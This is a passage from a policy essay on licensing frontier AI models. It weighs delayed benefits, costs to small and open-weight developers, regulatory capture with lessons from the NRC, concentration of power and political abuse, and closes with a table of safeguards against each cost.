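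This argument is persuasive where defenders can act quickly. A software company with a good model can find a flaw and write a fix within days. But hospitals may take months to install the fix, and nobody can vaccinate a country as fast as a virus spreads. A short delay in release could give defenders some of the time they need to build resilience, if they had the model in the meantime. In the spring of 2026, the White House instead stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos for defence. Giving defenders early access makes a delay less harmful, but officials will probably choose large, well-known organisations and leave out the small clinics that need help most.

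### Small firms and open-weight developers

No developer has had to apply for a frontier AI licence, so no estimate of what one would cost a developer is reliable yet, including any from 2025 or 2026. A calculation can still show who the cost would hurt.

Suppose an application costs $20 million in staff time, tests and security. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research would hardly notice. The combined design also covers any training run above 10^25 operations, however small the company. At about half its top speed, an Nvidia H100 chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so the smallest covered run takes

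*10^25 ÷ (5 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^10 chip-seconds*

or about 5.6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $11 million, and the application would almost triple the bill. For a run ten times larger, it would add about 18%.

The Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, objects that pre-approval would "raise barriers to entry", in a comment that thezvi quotes. Supporters can reply that a high compute threshold exempts nearly everyone, since only five to ten American companies are at the frontier. That reply will weaken over time if training becomes more efficient and the authority lowers the threshold in response, because the licence will then reach smaller and smaller companies. A fixed fee, or public funding of the kind Longstreth and colleagues recommend for the NRC, would help these companies with the authority's charges but not with the cost of guarding model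 weights.

Open-weight developers give their models away, so they have no sales to cover the cost of an application. They also can't monitor users or withdraw a model once they publish its weights, so a licence that required either would in effect ban open-weight release. Stout thinks restrictions on open weights would give a few American companies a "legally protected moat". That is a real drawback, and it is hard to avoid for the most dangerous models, because the reason for controlling their publication is that they can't be recalled. The authority could limit the damage by letting developers publish anything below the capability threshold without permission.

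### Can the authority stay independent of the companies?

Economists say an industry has captured its regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, was supposed to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. In 1956, while the commission's staff was still reviewing Fermi 1, a new kind of reactor near Detroit, the chairman promised to attend the groundbreaking. The commission then granted the permit even though its expert committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor would be safe. Part of the fuel later melted, though no radiation escaped. In 1974 Congress separated the job of regulating nuclear power from the job of promoting it.

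An AI authority could repeat this mistake if Congress put it inside the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. Even an independent authority would depend on the leading companies for experts and technical advice. Those companies could persuade it to require the security systems they had already built, which would shut out newcomers, and to reject rules that would slow their own work. Guerra and Khlaaf describe AI companies already trying to influence licensing in another industry, by pressing governments to speed up nuclear licensing so that they can get more electricity for their data centres.

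Capture isn't inevitable, and a regulator can also be too harsh. In 1994 several utilities paid for a survey of their own plants, in which 41% of employees said the NRC had retaliated when they didn't do what it asked. Three years later, congressional auditors criticised the agency for tolerating declining performance at some plants. The NRC responded in 2000 with a system that grades each problem by how much it matters to safety. Longstreth and colleagues report that both the industry and a former director of the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety project praised it. An AI authority could publish similar grades, making it easier to see whether it treated large developers more gently than small ones.

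### Who would end up with the most power?

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard argues that licensing would give a few companies and governments the full power of AI, while everyone else got only the products those few chose to sell. He thinks this imbalance could be more dangerous than misuse by ordinary people if AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing believe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if everyone depends on a few models, a single flaw could affect everyone at once.

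Frontier AI is already concentrated, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. Even without licensing, those companies can keep their best models for themselves. Howard's objection is most convincing against a licence that covers only release. If Larch could use its model freely but needed permission to sell it, a refusal would leave Larch with an advantage that nobody else could buy. Licensing internal use as well would reduce this problem, and so would giving independent researchers access.

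Neither measure limits the government. The Atomic Energy Act forbids private citizens to own nuclear weapons but leaves the state with thousands of them. An AI law that exempted the armed forces and intelligence agencies would leave a similar exception, and a government could use a powerful model against its own citizens much more easily than it could use a bomb. Congress could put the agencies' models under the same security and monitoring rules, with inspectors who report to Congress, but it would have to trust officials to reveal their secret work.

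### Favouritism, retaliation and demands about content

Political abuse differs from capture in that the official seeks the advantage, rather than the company. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress imagines a president giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He also imagines a president holding up one company's model while approving one from a rival company in which the president's family had invested. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened.

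An official who wants to punish a company can delay its application instead of refusing it. If Larch loses $25 million for every day it waits, a 30-day request for more information costs it $750 million, and Larch has no refusal to challenge in court. Frances Kelsey used repeated requests for information to keep thalidomide off the American market. An official angry about something Larch's chief executive had said could do the same to Larch. A federal judge has already ruled that the Pentagon retaliated illegally against Anthropic for its public criticism.

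Officials could also demand changes to a model's answers. Trump has issued an order against "woke AI", and Conner fears that the administration could secretly make release conditional on a model's political content. Such a demand would probably violate the First Amendment, but a court could strike it down only if someone revealed it. A company that had spent billions of dollars on a model might prefer to change a few answers about immigration or the last election and keep the demand secret.

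### Is a statute safer than informal control?

Informal decisions favour well-connected companies, as Neil Chilson warned when the White House refused to widen access to Mythos. Under a good statute, Larch would know the standard in advance and could compare its treatment with that of other applicants. Thezvi thinks a formal system limited to the largest models could be right if the procedures are hard to abuse, but he expects the government to design it badly.

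The Abundance Institute's objection applies to both systems, since the institute considers this power "ripe for abuse no matter the administration". A statute could make abuse easier. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary had to stretch export law to stop Anthropic's models, which exposed his order to a legal challenge. Under a licensing law, an official could stop a model by not acting on its application.

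Congress can try to protect an authority by making it independent, but the NRC's recent history shows how weak that protection can be. Its commissioners serve fixed terms, yet Trump fired one, Christopher Hanson, in 2025. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* argues that executive orders have let politics interfere with nuclear safety. A statute also doesn't stop inspectors from applying informal pressure, since the nuclear workers who complained of retaliation in 1994 were dealing with an agency that had detailed rules.

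A narrow statute still seems better than leaving officials to improvise, provided that it also forbids them to use other means to restrict models over the concerns it covers. Otherwise, officials could informally pressure a developer to accept further restrictions even after it had complied with the law.

### Which safeguards help with which cost?

| Cost | Safeguards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
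| Delayed benefits | Few covered models, early access for defenders, automatic permission to sell access after a deadline | Covered models still wait, and many defenders get no early access |
| Barriers to entry | Size thresholds, fixed fees or public funding | Small developers of covered models still have to pay for security |
| Capture | No duty to promote AI, evaluators paid from a central fund, published grades | The experts still come from a few companies |
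| Concentration of power | Licences for internal use, access for researchers, inspection of government models | Few organisations can afford frontier training |
| Political abuse | Written reasons, a public record of contacts with applicants, a ban on political content conditions, court review | Officials can delay, and companies may not complain |

Some safeguards make other problems worse. Court review protects Larch from a biased official, but it lets a rich developer prolong a dispute over a justified refusal. Publishing the reasons for each decision exposes favouritism but may help attackers if the authority isn't careful. Automatic permission after a deadline stops officials from punishing a company through delay, though it lets a friendly official approve a model by letting the deadline pass, without signing the decision.

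Conner would also let Congress overturn a president's restriction on a model. This could help if the abuse were flagrant, but a president's party would rarely vote against him, and Congress could probably not vote on every release. An expiry date would be a stronger check. If the licensing law lapsed after five years, the authority would have to show Congress what it had approved, how long applicants had waited and which dangers it had found. But the companies it regulated could lobby for weaker rules at the same time.

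Speed is the hardest problem for developers who rely on the courts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in February 2026. A judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action in late March but did not rule it illegal until August. Even if a developer gets temporary relief within weeks, a rival may have released a better model by then, and the official who caused the delay will have succeeded.
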